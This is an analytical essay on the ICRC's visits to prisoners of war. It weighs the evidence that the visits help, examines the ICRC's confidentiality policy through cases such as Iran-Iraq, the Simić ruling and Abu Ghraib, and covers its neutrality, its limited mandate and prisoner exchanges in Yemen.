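The largest body of evidence from the Second World War comes from the inspectors' reports. Vourkoutiotis's *The Prisoners of War and German High Command* (2003) is a study of German treatment of British and American prisoners, based on archives in Germany, Britain, the United States and Canada. According to the publisher's description, it compares the policy of the German armed forces' high command with reports on almost a thousand visits by Red Cross and protecting-power inspectors. That is nearly twice the number of camps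 the ICRC visited in the First World War, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the first counts visits by two services and the second counts camps.

For a 2005 journal article, Vourkoutiotis collected every such report he could find in the British, American and Canadian national archives. The reports covered transit camps, camps for ordinary soldiers and camps for officers. He examined material conditions, harassment and serious violations of the 1929 Convention. Conditions were "satisfactory" for most of the war years, and the German armed forces rarely mistreated men once Germany had accepted them as prisoners of war.

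The finding carries some weight because the ICRC and the protecting powers were separate services. An important limit is that it covers only prisoners already accepted into the camp system. A man whom the Germans shot on capture, or handed to the police instead of the army, would not have been in a camp that inspectors visited, so the finding does not measure the dangers of reaching one.

The study also does not show that the visits caused the decent treatment. Vourkoutiotis used the inspectors' reports as evidence of how far the German army carried out its own policy. To measure the effect of inspection, he would have needed to compare these camps with similar ones that inspectors rarely or never entered. Germany also had other reasons to treat these men tolerably, including the fact that Britain and the United States held German prisoners.

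Comparing Soviet prisoners who died in German hands without ICRC protection to prisoners who had it is a misleading way to judge how much camp visits help. Germany had decided on other grounds to treat Soviet prisoners far worse, and the same attitude made it unwilling to admit visitors. Much of the difference in deaths would presumably have existed even if a few delegates had got in.

The same problem affects any comparison between countries today. Aeschlimann says authorities who accept ICRC visits often do so because they want detainees to be treated humanely. If he is right, prisons open to the ICRC would tend to be better than closed ones even if the visits achieved nothing. A researcher could partly avoid this by following the same prisons before and after visits began, or by comparing places that delegates reached early with places they reached late. But it would still be hard to know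 what conditions were like before the first visit, because outsiders were not there to record them.

Farré complains that studies of humanitarian work often overlook its effectiveness, and that the argument over the ICRC's silence about the Holocaust has drawn attention away from what its operations achieved. Confidentiality also limits research on recent visits. Vourkoutiotis could read wartime reports because copies had ended up in government archives, but researchers usually cannot read reports on a prison that the ICRC visited last year.

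Most of the remaining evidence comes from the ICRC and its staff. Aeschlimann claims that visits can prevent some abuse simply by taking place. He adds that they can help prisoners even if the camp does not improve, because for months or years the delegate may be the only friendly person a prisoner can speak to without fear. He gives reasons for these claims but no measurements. He also concedes that delegates who visit only occasionally cannot guarantee anyone's safety, and that the authorities remain responsible for it. These admissions are more persuasive because they go against his interest.

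It is easier to show that visits bring material help. In the ICRC's *What we do for detainees*, Kebede, an inmate of Dessie prison in Ethiopia, says that he and the others now have mattresses, running water and electricity from a generator. The ICRC chose the quotation, but it supplied the mattresses itself, so the cause of that improvement is clear. It is much harder to show that guards beat fewer people because a visitor might ask about it. The two kinds of benefit are connected, since a doctor or engineer can work inside a prison only if the authorities let the ICRC in.

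Visits probably do some good where the authorities are at least half willing to listen, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### What delegates can miss

Delegates need to know that a place exists before they can ask to see it, and a captor who has never admitted to holding a man can keep him in a police station, a military base or an ordinary prison far from the front. Prisoners are hardest to reach in the early days of captivity. By the time a prisoner arrives in a permanent camp, his interrogation may be over and his injuries may have healed.

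In the war in Ukraine, for example, a properly conducted visit to Donetsk could still miss captured members of the Azov brigade held elsewhere. Ukrinform's *ICRC representatives manage to visit places of detention of POWs* reports that delegates got into sites in Donetsk and Horlivka, two cities under Russian occupation. The article also includes a statement by Ukraine's headquarters for prisoners of war that it did not know where Russia was holding all the Azov prisoners. After an attack at Olenivka, where some of them had been, Russia had moved them to different prisons and kept them isolated.

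Private interviews help to some extent in finding hidden prisoners. Prisoners can tell delegates about the places they passed through and who they left behind there, so the ICRC has names to ask about. The method fails if the hidden prisoners never mix with anyone who meets a delegate.

Captors can also let delegates see the prisoners but fake the conditions. A commandant who has notice of a visit can clean the latrines, issue blankets and serve a proper meal. Delegates can catch this by asking prisoners what they ate last week, if the prisoners feel able to answer, or by returning soon afterwards. A captor willing to keep up the improvements for months can still deceive them, though some prisoners will have eaten better during that time.

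Fear of reprisals is harder to overcome. A prisoner who makes no complaint may have nothing to complain about or may be frightened, and the delegate cannot tell which. The ICRC's rule on consent protects frightened prisoners, but if several describe torture and none will let the delegates repeat it, the delegates cannot use what they have heard in their talks with the commandant. A complaint can also identify the prisoner who made it even if his name is withheld, for instance if he was the only man in the punishment cell that week. A return visit may reveal a reprisal, but only after it has happened.

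Some ill-treatment leaves little visible evidence. Aeschlimann writes that most victims of torture find its psychological side more traumatic than the physical, and that it is distinctly harder to identify. A delegate cannot photograph a threat against a man's family or the effect of weeks without sleep, and so depends on what the prisoner is able to tell.

### Visits in the war between Russia and Ukraine

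In December 2022, delegates visited prisoners on both sides of the front within the same two weeks. The ICRC's announcement, *Russia-Ukraine international armed conflict*, says each visit to the Ukrainian prisoners lasted two days. The delegates brought books, blankets, warm clothes and soap, and carried short messages back to families. Some prisoners told their relatives not to worry, and others asked for cigarettes, socks and sweets. The ICRC called the visits progress but said it still needed to see all the prisoners, repeatedly and in private.

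The ICRC still visits prisoners in Ukraine, but its last visit in Russia was in 2024, as its spokeswoman confirmed in The Straits Times' *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia*. By the end of August 2026 it had visited more than 9,800 prisoners of war since the full-scale invasion, "mainly in Ukraine". That was about 1,700 more than the 8,094 that the ICRC's *Facts and Figures* (2026) gives for the end of 2025.

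These totals cannot show what share of the prisoners the ICRC has reached, because they accumulate over more than four years, during which the two sides have exchanged thousands of men. Ukrainian authorities said in February 2026 that about 7,000 Ukrainians and nearly 4,000 Russians were in captivity, according to RFE/RL's *Red Cross Chief Says Seeking Greater Access To Prisoners Of War*. Russia, where the ICRC had less access, therefore held most of the prisoners.

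In Ukraine the work has become fairly routine. Pierre Krähenbühl, the ICRC's director-general, visited a camp for Russian prisoners in Lviv that month, and the ICRC says it has regular access there. Much of its delegates' work is practical. During 2025 the ICRC gave crutches, glasses, wheelchairs and other aids to 1,723 prisoners of war, and dressings and drug kits for burns and wounds to 632. It trained 150 camp staff in how the law requires them to treat prisoners, and gave the prison health service two ambulances and a portable X-ray machine, which is used partly to screen for tuberculosis.

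Delegates need to keep coming back to check on prisoners' medical care. The ICRC's *Dnipro* (2026), an article on prisoners of war in that Ukrainian city, describes finding a doctor as only one step. The patient must also be examined in time, referred to a specialist if necessary, and treated without interruption. A delegate could confirm on one visit that a clinic exists, but would need a second to find out whether a man with tuberculosis was still getting his tablets.

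For prisoners in Russia, the ICRC has to rely on other sources. Krähenbühl told RFE/RL that it collects information from families and released prisoners, and raises problems directly with the parties. This information can show a good deal about how Russian prisons treated people in the past, but it doesn't let a delegate ask to see a particular prisoner now or return later to check on him. This lack of access is serious because United Nations investigators have gathered evidence of systematic torture in Russian detention, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Red Cross says no access to Ukrainian POWs in two years* (2026). Russia denies mistreating prisoners.

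In October 2026 Russia let Cardinal Matteo Zuppi, an envoy of Pope Leo XIV, visit Ukrainian prisoners, according to Ukraine's human rights commissioner, Dmytro Lubinets. *Pope's envoy becomes first foreign representative to gain access to Ukrainian POWs* (Murdoch, 2026) describes him as the first foreign representative to do so since 2022. This seems to conflict with the ICRC's record of visits in Russia up to 2024, unless the description excludes the ICRC or covers only envoys of states. Zuppi's visit may have comforted the men he met and their families, but protecting the men afterwards would require someone to return with their names to check on them.

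## What the ICRC keeps confidential and when it speaks publicly

After visiting a prison camp, the ICRC usually reports what it learned only to the authority that runs the camp, though prisoners' families, foreign governments and war crimes lawyers would often like to know too. It has published its rules on exceptions, so outsiders can compare its conduct in a particular war with those rules.

### The written policy

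The ICRC explained how it responds to violations of the law of war in memoranda in 1939 and 1951, and adopted fuller guidelines in 1981. It published them partly so that governments could predict how it would behave. The current guidelines, *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), replaced the 1981 version after new international courts and a wider variety of armed groups had changed the ICRC's working conditions. They cover unlawful attacks as well as the treatment of prisoners, and the ICRC also applies them to unrest that falls short of war.

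The ICRC first raises a problem confidentially with the party responsible, at whatever level it thinks can fix the problem. In every visit report, it reminds the authorities that the report is for them alone and that they may not release any part of it.

A government that publishes extracts from an ICRC report can choose only the passages that flatter it or damage its predecessor. In Iran, the authorities gave the press extracts from a report on prisons that ICRC delegates had visited in 1977, under the Shah. According to its annual report for 1980, the ICRC responded by releasing all its reports on those visits and warning that it reserved the right to publish the full text whenever a government published an incomplete one.

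The ICRC describes its confidentiality as conditional on the authorities taking its recommendations seriously. If they do not, it has three further options.

The ICRC can also approach third parties, usually by asking a government to use its influence over the offender. It calls this humanitarian mobilisation. The legal basis is article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, in which states promise to "ensure respect" for the treaties as well as to respect them. The ICRC may share confidential information for this purpose, but only as much as necessary and only with someone it trusts to keep the information private. It does not advise the third party on what to do.

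The ICRC can also state publicly that its dialogue with a party is going badly. It may mention the problem in general terms, but it does not give details, offer a legal opinion or reveal what it has recommended. One purpose is to keep people from taking its silence as a sign that conditions are acceptable.

The last option is public condemnation, in which the ICRC declares that acts attributable to a party violate the law of war. It reserves the right to do this if four conditions hold:

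- the violations are major, and are repeated or likely to be repeated;
- delegates have seen them, or reliable and verifiable sources have established them;
- confidential representations, and any approaches to third parties, have failed to end them;
- publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

Unlike the other conditions, the one about the victims' interest requires a prediction. The ICRC says it must consider people's long-term interests as well as their immediate ones, which tends to favour silence, since there will always be other prisoners whom delegates hope to reach later. It also says that its responsibility is greater when it witnesses particularly serious events that the public does not know about, which favours speaking. It gives no method for weighing the two. Even when all the conditions hold, the ICRC reserves the right to speak but does not promise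 to do so. A critic will therefore find it hard to show that any particular silence broke the rules.

### The appeal over Iran and Iraq in 1983

The ICRC used its last option during the Iran-Iraq war, which began in September 1980. On 9 May 1983 it sent an appeal to every state that had joined the Geneva Conventions, with a memorandum describing violations by both sides. In the appeal, *The Memorandum of May 7, 1983* (1983), it listed its conditions for going public and said they had been met. In a press release two days after sending the appeal, excerpted in MERIP's *Excerpts from International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) press release* (1984), it said it had felt "in duty bound" to act.

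The violations were major and repeated. Iran said it held 45,000 to 50,000 Iraqi prisoners, but the ICRC had been able to register only 30,000 of them, which left the families of the others without news. Only 7,000 had received regular visits. Iraq had hidden several hundred Iranian prisoners from the delegates since the start of the war, deported tens of thousands of Iranian civilians and bombed towns indiscriminately. Soldiers on both sides had executed captives.

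The ICRC had stronger evidence for some of its claims than for others. Its delegates visited camps in Iraq every month and had lists of names to prove that prisoners were missing from those camps. In Iran, where delegates had made almost no proper visits for a year, the ICRC relied on "concordant information" from several sources for its statement that prisoners had died or been injured in violent events in some camps. Its registers also showed far fewer wounded enemies in hospitals on both sides than the number of healthy prisoners would suggest, which supported its charge that soldiers were killing the wounded or leaving them to die.

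The ICRC had tried private methods. Its president, Alexandre Hay, went to Baghdad twice and Tehran once in 1981, and senior officials followed in October 1982 and February 1983. According to the ICRC's annual reports, Iran repeatedly allowed visits and then obstructed them. In August 1981 the delegates suspended their work for two months because Iran would not accept private interviews. In July 1982 they had to stop again, and the ICRC recalled half its Tehran staff. Its private appeals had achieved more in Iraq, where visits met the treaty's standards and letters were getting through, but the problem of the hidden prisoners remained after two and a half years.

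The ICRC accused both governments in one document, which is a little awkward given this difference. It later wrote that the situation of prisoners in the two countries was "very different in degree". The single appeal protected its neutrality, and careful readers could see from it which side had closed its camps, but hasty readers might have concluded that the two governments were equally to blame.

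It is harder to say whether the appeal helped the prisoners. Iran let the delegates resume work on 11 June 1983, and by the end of the month they had registered more than 12,000 new names, compared with only 2,400 in four weeks that spring. They also visited four camps on their own terms. Serious incidents in two camps followed, a delegate was expelled, and the work was suspended again at the end of July. In Iraq the ICRC noticed better discipline from the autumn and registered several dozen of the hidden prisoners. In January 1984 Iraq released 190 Iranian captives, 87 of whom were severely wounded or sick.

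In a second memorandum, in February 1984, the ICRC said that the results it had hoped for had been achieved "only to a very limited degree". It also reported that some of the certificates it had received for Iraqi soldiers "killed in action" were for men who had been prisoners in Iran for years, and whom its delegates had registered and visited in the camps there. Probably nobody else outside Iran could have noticed this.

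The ICRC's visits to prisoners in Iraq stopped twelve days after it issued this second appeal and did not resume until mid-May. The timing looks like retaliation, but the ICRC refers only to differences and "misunderstandings", which Hay travelled to Baghdad to clear up. Visits in Iran resumed on 19 May and ended in October after fatal violence at the Gorgan camp. In November the ICRC appealed to the world's governments for a third time.

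Other governments and the United Nations did take some notice. In June 1984 the Secretary-General recalled the appeals in a note to member states (United Nations, 1984), and a UN mission later examined the treatment of prisoners in both countries. The United Nations report on that mission urged that the ICRC be enabled to continue its work. But in August 1989, a year after the cease-fire, the ICRC's new president, Cornelio Sommaruga, said that tens of thousands of prisoners were still waiting in camps and had become "hostages of international negotiations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989).

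The appeals did not end the ICRC's access, and the first may have gained it one very productive month in Iran. The ICRC had much less access to lose in Iran, where it was already almost shut out, than in Iraq, where it was visiting about 7,000 men every month. A policy of silence helps prisoners more when the captor is letting delegates in than when the camps are closed.

### Keeping delegates out of court

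The ICRC can decide whether to make a public statement, but a court might remove that choice by calling a delegate as a witness. Under the 2005 policy, the ICRC does not testify or hand over confidential documents in cases about particular violations. It also will not act as a commission of inquiry, though if all parties ask, it may suggest outsiders to serve on one.

The leading case, that of Blagoje Simić and others, came before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN had set up to try war crimes. Prosecutors wanted to call a man who had interpreted for ICRC delegates during visits to places of detention and an exchange of civilians in Bosnia. He had approached the prosecutors himself and was willing to testify. They said his evidence would help prove the guilt of some of the accused. But he had signed a pledge of discretion when the ICRC employed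 him, and the ICRC objected to his testifying.

The prosecutors argued that judges should weigh the ICRC's interest in secrecy against the importance of the evidence in each case. They offered to conceal the source of the evidence, and noted that the ICRC's secrecy was not complete because it sometimes spoke publicly about violations. The ICRC answered that the content of the testimony would reveal its source, and that even a rumour of co-operation would damage its access to prisoners. It submitted an affidavit from General Sir Rupert Smith, who said that the Bosnian Serbs had let the ICRC evacuate civilians from the Bosnian enclave of Žepa in 1995 because they saw it as independent, and that those civilians would most likely have died otherwise.

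The ICTY (1999) ruled for the ICRC on 27 July 1999. Judges Patrick Robinson and Mohamed Bennouna reasoned that the Geneva Conventions give the ICRC tasks and must be read as also giving it the means to carry them out, including confidentiality. In their view, states that ratified the Conventions had therefore accepted a duty to keep the ICRC's information out of court. Since 188 states had ratified them and state practice supported the rule, the judges held that it was also customary international law, which bound the tribunal. They concluded that the ICRC's right to keep its information out of court was absolute, so they did not weigh it against other interests. They also noted that the ICRC did not use its public statements to accuse particular people.

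The third judge, David Hunt, agreed that the interpreter should not testify but rejected most of this reasoning. In his separate opinion, he accepted that states had promised the ICRC immunity in their own courts, but doubted that they had promised it before international criminal courts, which did not exist in their present form in 1949. He thought judges might need to make the final decision on whether an ICRC employee testifies, for example when the evidence is vital to prove an accused person's innocence, or to prove guilt in a trial of "transcendental importance".

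The example of the innocent defendant is more troubling. As Hunt observed, the ICRC would suffer the same damage whichever side its employee testified for, so its policy gives it a reason to refuse both. He did not think a person's liberty should depend on the discretion of the body whose interests were at stake. He compared the ICRC to the police, who in some legal systems may keep an informer's name secret unless it is needed to show that the accused is innocent. ICTY's *Decision on the Prosecution Motion under Rule 73* (1999) summarised his own test as whether the evidence was so essential to a party's case that it outweighed the risk of serious harm from the breach of confidence. He expected this to be rare, and found that in this case the balance clearly favoured the ICRC.

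Hunt's reading of what states had agreed to seems more careful than the majority's, which inferred a rule for international courts from treaties whose drafters had probably never considered the question. States soon gave a clearer answer when they wrote the rules of the new International Criminal Court. The ICRC (2016) describes the court's Rule 73 as a consensus among more than 100 states. Under it, the ICRC's information is privileged unless the ICRC waives the privilege or does not object in writing, or the information is already in its public documents. Judges who think the evidence is of great importance must consult the ICRC but cannot overrule it, so the innocent defendant Hunt described could still be refused the evidence.

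The rule still lets prosecutors use the same facts if they obtain them independently, so a former prisoner can tell the court what he once told a delegate. The privilege therefore hinders prosecutors most when the delegate is the only surviving witness, or the only one a court would believe.

By April 2015 the ICRC also had privileges and immunities in the national law of 103 countries. It interprets its right of non-disclosure broadly, applying it to public inquiries, freedom of information requests, and copies of its letters held by governments. This protects the ICRC's relations with governments, but it also helps a government keep its citizens from learning what delegates told it about its prisons.

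### Abu Ghraib

The best-known test of private pressure in recent decades took place in Iraq after the American-led invasion of March 2003. Between the end of March and late October, ICRC delegates made 29 visits to 14 places where the coalition held prisoners.

Some early complaints brought quick results. On 1 April the ICRC complained to a political adviser at the coalition's headquarters in Qatar about the abuse of prisoners during interrogation at Umm Qasr, in southern Iraq. Interrogators there immediately stopped the systematic use of hoods and plastic handcuffs. In July the ICRC sent the coalition about 50 allegations of ill-treatment in the military intelligence section of Camp Cropper, near Baghdad airport. The military closed that section soon afterwards, and ICRC delegates found that abuse of the prisoners concerned declined sharply.

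In mid-October delegates visited Abu Ghraib, a large prison west of Baghdad. They found that guards were keeping men naked in dark, empty concrete cells. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation, and the intelligence officer in charge of interrogation said this was "part of the process". The ICRC put its findings in writing in November. The army's reply, dated 24 December, defended the isolation of some prisoners as a military necessity.

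Most of the photographs that later made the prison notorious date from October to December 2003, so guards continued to abuse prisoners after the delegates had complained and while the army was considering its answer. The criminal investigation began in January 2004 because a soldier, Joseph Darby, gave army investigators a disc of the pictures, not because of the ICRC's complaint. In February the ICRC gave the coalition a report that combined its findings from across Iraq. CBS broadcast some of the photographs on 28 April, and on 7 May the Wall Street Journal published extracts from the confidential report.

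The ICRC had not leaked the report and protested at its publication. Pierre Krähenbühl, then the ICRC's director of operations and now its director-general, told journalists that the organisation had raised these problems with the coalition repeatedly during 2003, and that its findings pointed to a pattern, not isolated acts by a few soldiers. An army inquiry published that August criticised leaders for failing to respond properly when the ICRC reported abuse.

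Private pressure worked at Umm Qasr and Camp Cropper but failed at Abu Ghraib. One plausible reason is that private pressure depends on finding an officer who thinks the practice is wrong, or at least embarrassing. At Abu Ghraib, the delegates complained to people who considered nakedness and isolation useful methods. Higher officers could have overruled these people, but the complaints did not persuade them to do so in time.

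By the end of 2003, the ICRC had some grounds for condemning the abuse publicly. Its delegates had seen serious violations themselves, and the December reply suggested that private appeals in Baghdad were failing. But the ICRC could still appeal privately to Washington, where its president, Jakob Kellenberger, met senior officials in January. The delegates also had not seen the worst of what the photographs showed. A public statement in December would have described naked men in dark cells, without pictures, and American officials would probably have disputed it. It might still have frightened someone into stopping the abuse several weeks earlier, which would have mattered a good deal to the men in those cells.

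### The case against silence

Critics of the ICRC also cite older cases, such as the war in Ethiopia. Italy invaded in October 1935 and soon began to use mustard gas, although both countries had joined the 1925 treaty that banned it. Marcel Junod, an ICRC delegate and a doctor, saw Ethiopians with gas burns in March 1936 and reported them to headquarters in Geneva. That spring the League of Nations asked the ICRC for its information on the use of gas, but the ICRC declined, citing its neutrality.

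The usual justification for silence was weak in this war. Italy had turned down the ICRC's offer of services, so the ICRC had no delegates on the Italian side of the front and no camp visits there to lose. Publishing might not have changed much for the Ethiopians, because the League already had evidence of gas from other doctors and had not stopped the invasion. But the ICRC had appealed to governments in 1918 to give up poison gas, and it then withheld first-hand proof that gas was being used. During the Iran-Iraq war, by contrast, it spoke publicly. According to its annual report, it stated in March 1984, after a medical survey in Iran, that the use of prohibited substances on the battlefield violated the law of war. By then it had also had to reckon with its decision in October 1942, during the Holocaust, to drop a public appeal.

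The quarrel that most divided humanitarian workers was over Biafra, a region that tried to secede from Nigeria in 1967. The federal government blockaded it, and a great many people, especially children, starved. The ICRC ran a large airlift of food and brought in doctors from the French Red Cross, who had agreed not to comment publicly on what they saw. Some of the doctors came to believe that they were watching a genocide and that keeping quiet made them accomplices. In November 1968, Bernard Kouchner and Max Récamier described in Le Monde what they had seen. Three years later, they and others founded Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, known in English as Doctors Without Borders).

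MSF's first charter committed its members to neutrality and to staying out of states' internal affairs, although people often describe MSF as an organisation created to speak out. The doctors were right about the famine in Biafra but wrong about the Nigerian government's intentions. The extermination that many had feared did not follow Biafra's surrender in January 1970. The doctors had worked on one side of the front, in a territory whose leaders were using pictures of starving children to win foreign support. Eyewitnesses can accurately describe what they see in a hospital ward and still misjudge what a distant government intends.

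The doctors' objection to silence does not depend on whether they were right about genocide. A captor that admits delegates can improve its reputation by telling foreign critics that the Red Cross visits its prisons. If the ICRC then says nothing, the captor gets this benefit without having to improve conditions. The ICRC can threaten to speak publicly, but it speaks out so rarely that a government may reasonably discount the threat. Meanwhile, governments that might have put pressure on the captor, and voters who might have pushed them to do so, lack the information they would need.

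### The ICRC's reply

The ICRC keeps what its delegates see confidential mainly because, as it argued in the Simić case, captors would stop admitting them if their observations might come out later. In its 2016 memorandum, the ICRC adds that officials speak more frankly in private and can change course without appearing to give in. It also argues that delegates' lives depend on fighters not regarding them as spies or future witnesses, since they move around war zones without armed protection.

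The ICRC also points out that journalists, human rights groups, UN investigators and courts can accuse a government in public, and it describes its own method as complementary to theirs. This answers much of the criticism wherever those others can find out what is happening, but it does not help where only the ICRC has had access.

The expulsion of MSF's French section from Ethiopia in 1985 gives this argument some support. The section had publicly denounced the government's forced resettlement of famine victims, and when the government expelled it, its patients lost their doctors. But the following year, under pressure from donors, the government suspended resettlement for a time. It is uncertain how much MSF's statement contributed, because other critics were saying much the same thing. If it did contribute, speaking out may have saved more people than the lost clinics could have treated.

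Krähenbühl defended the ICRC's approach again in an interview with RFE/RL in Kyiv in February 2026, when Russia was refusing the access he wanted to Ukrainian prisoners. Asked what leverage he had, he said the ICRC works through dialogue and cannot impose visits. He said its long experience had convinced it that "quiet diplomacy" works best. He would not discuss reports of torture in public, or even say how many requests for access the ICRC had made.

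The ICRC no longer had camp visits in Russia for its silence to protect, but it still had other things to lose. Russia was sending it lists of names and handling prisoners' letters, and could stop doing both. Other governments, including those whose prisons ICRC delegates were visiting, would also notice if it denounced a party to a war. Krähenbühl did not spell these reasons out. Without them, outsiders will find it difficult to assess an appeal to long experience, since most of that experience is in confidential files.

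He was also less silent than he sounded. He said that Russia was not granting the access the ICRC wanted, which is roughly what the policy allows when dialogue is failing, and the ICRC's later statements in 2026 went further. The ICRC can say that it was refused entry without disclosing anything a prisoner told a delegate. It is harder to decide whether to publish what delegates and released prisoners have reported about torture.

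### What evidence would settle the argument

The ICRC's central claim in the Simić case was that it would lose access if it testified, but it conceded that this could not be fully verified. It had consistently refused to testify about any war since 1945, so nobody had seen what would happen if it did. It won the privilege not to testify, which makes such a test even less likely.

Public statements are easier to study, because the ICRC has made some. A researcher could list every public condemnation since 1981, with its date, and compare the number of visits and registrations in the months before and after. The figures for Iran and Iraq show that this comparison is possible but could easily mislead. The ICRC speaks publicly when its private efforts are failing, so access will often be poor both before and after a statement for the same reason. The researcher would also need similar cases in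 which the ICRC considered a statement and decided against it. Its archives should contain such cases, and it opens its files to researchers after several decades.

Leaks are in one respect a better test of the ICRC's fear that publicity drives governments away, because the ICRC does not choose when they happen. If governments elsewhere had become more reluctant to admit delegates in the months after Iran published extracts from ICRC reports in 1980, or after the report on Iraq leaked in 2004, that would support the fear. American forces went on admitting delegates to their prisons in Iraq after May 2004, which is mildly encouraging. But the leak came from a copy the ICRC had already handed over, so the Americans had less reason to blame the ICRC than if it had published the report itself.

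The ICRC could also show how often private representations succeed by publishing, without naming countries, the share of its recommendations that authorities carried out within, say, a year. If the share were high, silence would look reasonable. The critics would have the stronger case if it were low, and no higher in countries where the ICRC had never spoken publicly than in those where it had. The 2005 policy already ties confidentiality to the effect of private representations, so the ICRC must judge that effect in some way each time it decides to remain silent.

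## Neutrality and the limits of the mandate

The ICRC says nothing about who started a war or whose cause is just, because a government it called the aggressor would have a ready excuse to turn its delegates away. Keeping quiet about prison camps would then do it little good. It also stays out of several other matters that people might expect a humanitarian organisation to take up.

### Taking no side

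International law treats the decision to go to war separately from the way armies fight, and the ICRC deals only with the fighting and its victims. A captured invader has the same right to a doctor as a captured defender, so a delegate can do her work without deciding who the aggressor is. In March 2022 the United Nations General Assembly deplored Russia's aggression against Ukraine, but the ICRC calls the same war an "international armed conflict", the legal term for any war between states.

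Delegates have to keep their opinions to themselves. Jean Pictet, an ICRC lawyer who shaped much of its doctrine, described neutrality as a self-imposed discipline, "a brake applied to the impulsive urges of our feelings". The ICRC reprints the passage in its online casebook.

The ICRC can't avoid every judgement, because it has to decide which rules apply. For example, it describes the West Bank as occupied, since an occupying army has particular duties towards civilians under the Fourth Geneva Convention. Israel has long disputed that the Convention formally applies there. The ICRC regards its position as a reading of the law, not a view on who should own the land, but that distinction may not reassure an Israeli official.

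The ICRC's neutrality also includes a rule that it will talk to anyone who can influence the course of a conflict, whether or not other states recognise them. It reasons that talking to a group does not amount to recognising it, and that delegates need contacts on all sides to assess a situation and work safely.

The ICRC is also wary of friendly governments, some of which would like to run military, political and relief work under a single plan. It calls this a major source of difficulty. If an army hands out food in villages that give it information, insurgents may treat the next food lorry as part of the army. The ICRC therefore coordinates with other agencies but does not let any of them direct its work.

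Because all its members are Swiss, the ICRC could look like a branch of the Swiss foreign ministry. In 1993 it signed a headquarters agreement with the Swiss government that is meant to keep the two separate. Under the agreement, Swiss officials may not enter the ICRC's premises without its permission, its archives are inviolable, and it has immunity from Swiss courts. Switzerland accepts no international responsibility for what the ICRC does.

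This separation mattered in 2022, when Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia. That August, Russia rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. It did not apply the same reasoning to the ICRC, whose delegates visited prisoners on both sides of the front that December.

The personal links are harder to cut. Every ICRC president since 1987 had been a senior Swiss official or diplomat. That experience is useful in a job that consists largely of talking to governments, but it also means that these presidents had spent years thinking about Swiss interests. The danger is real, since the Swiss government influenced the ICRC's decision to drop its public appeal in 1942.

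### What the mandate leaves out

The ICRC has very few powers. Its mandate leaves out most of what a government at war would fear from an outside inspector, and each omission makes admitting the ICRC less risky for that government.

- The ICRC does not rule on the causes of a war, so a government can admit delegates without conceding that its invasion, or its rebellion, was wrong.
- It can't enforce anything, so the decision on each complaint remains with the state.
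- It does not prosecute or give evidence, so an officer who shows delegates around is not helping to build a case against himself.
- It does not set the terms of peace. A government that still hopes to win outright can accept visits and lists without being drawn into talks about territory or a ceasefire.
- It has no treaty right to see political prisoners in peacetime. When there is no war, the ICRC offers its services on the basis of the Movement's own statutes, and a state can decline. Joining the Geneva Conventions therefore commits a government to nothing about ICRC visits to the opponents it jails at home in quiet years.

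The last omission is the hardest on the people it affects, because a dissident may be in as much danger as a captured soldier. But the 1949 Geneva Conventions already required states to open their camps to outsiders during wars, and many states would probably have refused to sign if the rule had covered domestic prisons too. The ICRC has still gained access to many such prisons, one government at a time.

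The ICRC's work on artificial intelligence also stays within its usual subject, weapons and the law of war. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the ICRC's work does not extend to the safety of AI models in general.

### The monitoring plan of 2015

States have no regular meeting to discuss whether they are obeying the Geneva Conventions. Switzerland and the ICRC tried to create one. In Geneva in December 2015, they took their plan to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings governments and the Movement together every four years.

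They proposed only that states meet once a year to review successes and failures in applying the law of war. AFP's report in Digital Journal, *Red Cross meet fails to agree on global plan to track rules*, cites ICRC sources as saying the system was not intended to publish details of violations by particular countries. The conference's resolutions are not legally binding in any case.

More than 100 states attended, but they could not agree on the proposed meetings. A group led by Russia strongly opposed them, fearing they would come to resemble the reviews at the UN Human Rights Council, where governments' records are examined in public. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, said that states had missed an opportunity to help protect millions of people. The states agreed only to keep talking, and those talks ended a few years later without a result.

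The defeat is good evidence that states dislike oversight, but it does not show that most of the 196 parties to the Conventions opposed the plan. The conference seeks consensus, so a determined minority can block a plan that most delegations would have accepted.

The refusal to hold an annual meeting also seems odd, because the same states already have a duty to admit delegates to their prisoner-of-war camps, which is far more intrusive. The difference is probably who hears the results. A delegate reports in private to the government concerned and has no quarrel with it. At an annual meeting, that government would have faced its rivals, who might have used the occasion to embarrass it, whatever the rules on naming countries. If this is right, states will sometimes accept close inspection by a neutral visitor when they won't accept a mild discussion among themselves.

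The ICRC has since tried a softer approach. In 2024 it launched an initiative with Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa to rally political support for the law of war. By September 2025, 89 states had joined, as AFP reported in The Sun Malaysia (2025), and the founders were planning a high-level meeting for 2026. The initiative is much easier to join because it asks governments to endorse the law in general and does not review how any of them applies it.

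### Prisoner releases in Yemen

The war in Yemen shows what a body with so few powers can do. The Houthis, an armed movement from the north, seized the capital, Sanaa, in 2014, and a coalition led by Saudi Arabia intervened the next year on the side of the internationally recognised government. In Stockholm in December 2018, the government and the Houthis agreed to exchange prisoners. Neither recognises the other as legitimate, and each has had reason to fear freeing its prisoners and getting nobody back.

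The ICRC explains its part in these exchanges in *Yemen* (2026), a page answering families' questions. The two sides decide who goes free and when, then ask the ICRC to carry out the release. Delegates need access to every detainee on the list. They confirm each person's identity and willingness to go, since some may be afraid of what awaits them at home. Medical staff check that the detainees are fit to travel. The ICRC then flies them out and helps them contact their families. It does not publish the lists or confirm names.

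The first big operation followed talks in Montreux, Switzerland. On 15 and 16 October 2020 the ICRC carried 1,056 people on 11 flights between five cities in Yemen and Saudi Arabia. The releases were almost simultaneous, which reduced the risk that one side would collect its men and then keep the other's. It was the ICRC's largest wartime operation of this kind since May 1953, during the Korean War.

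The next operation took place in April 2023, when 15 flights carried 869 people to six cities over three days, according to ICRC's *Yemen & Saudi Arabia*. On 17 April, the ICRC moved another 104 people whom the Saudi-led coalition had decided to free on its own. This operation and the previous one returned 2,029 people in total.

Probably neither side would have let the other's aircraft collect the detainees. The government could hardly have sent planes into Sanaa, and it is hard to imagine a Houthi plane landing in Saudi Arabia. Both sides accepted the ICRC's planes because giving the ICRC landing rights conceded nothing about who governs Yemen.

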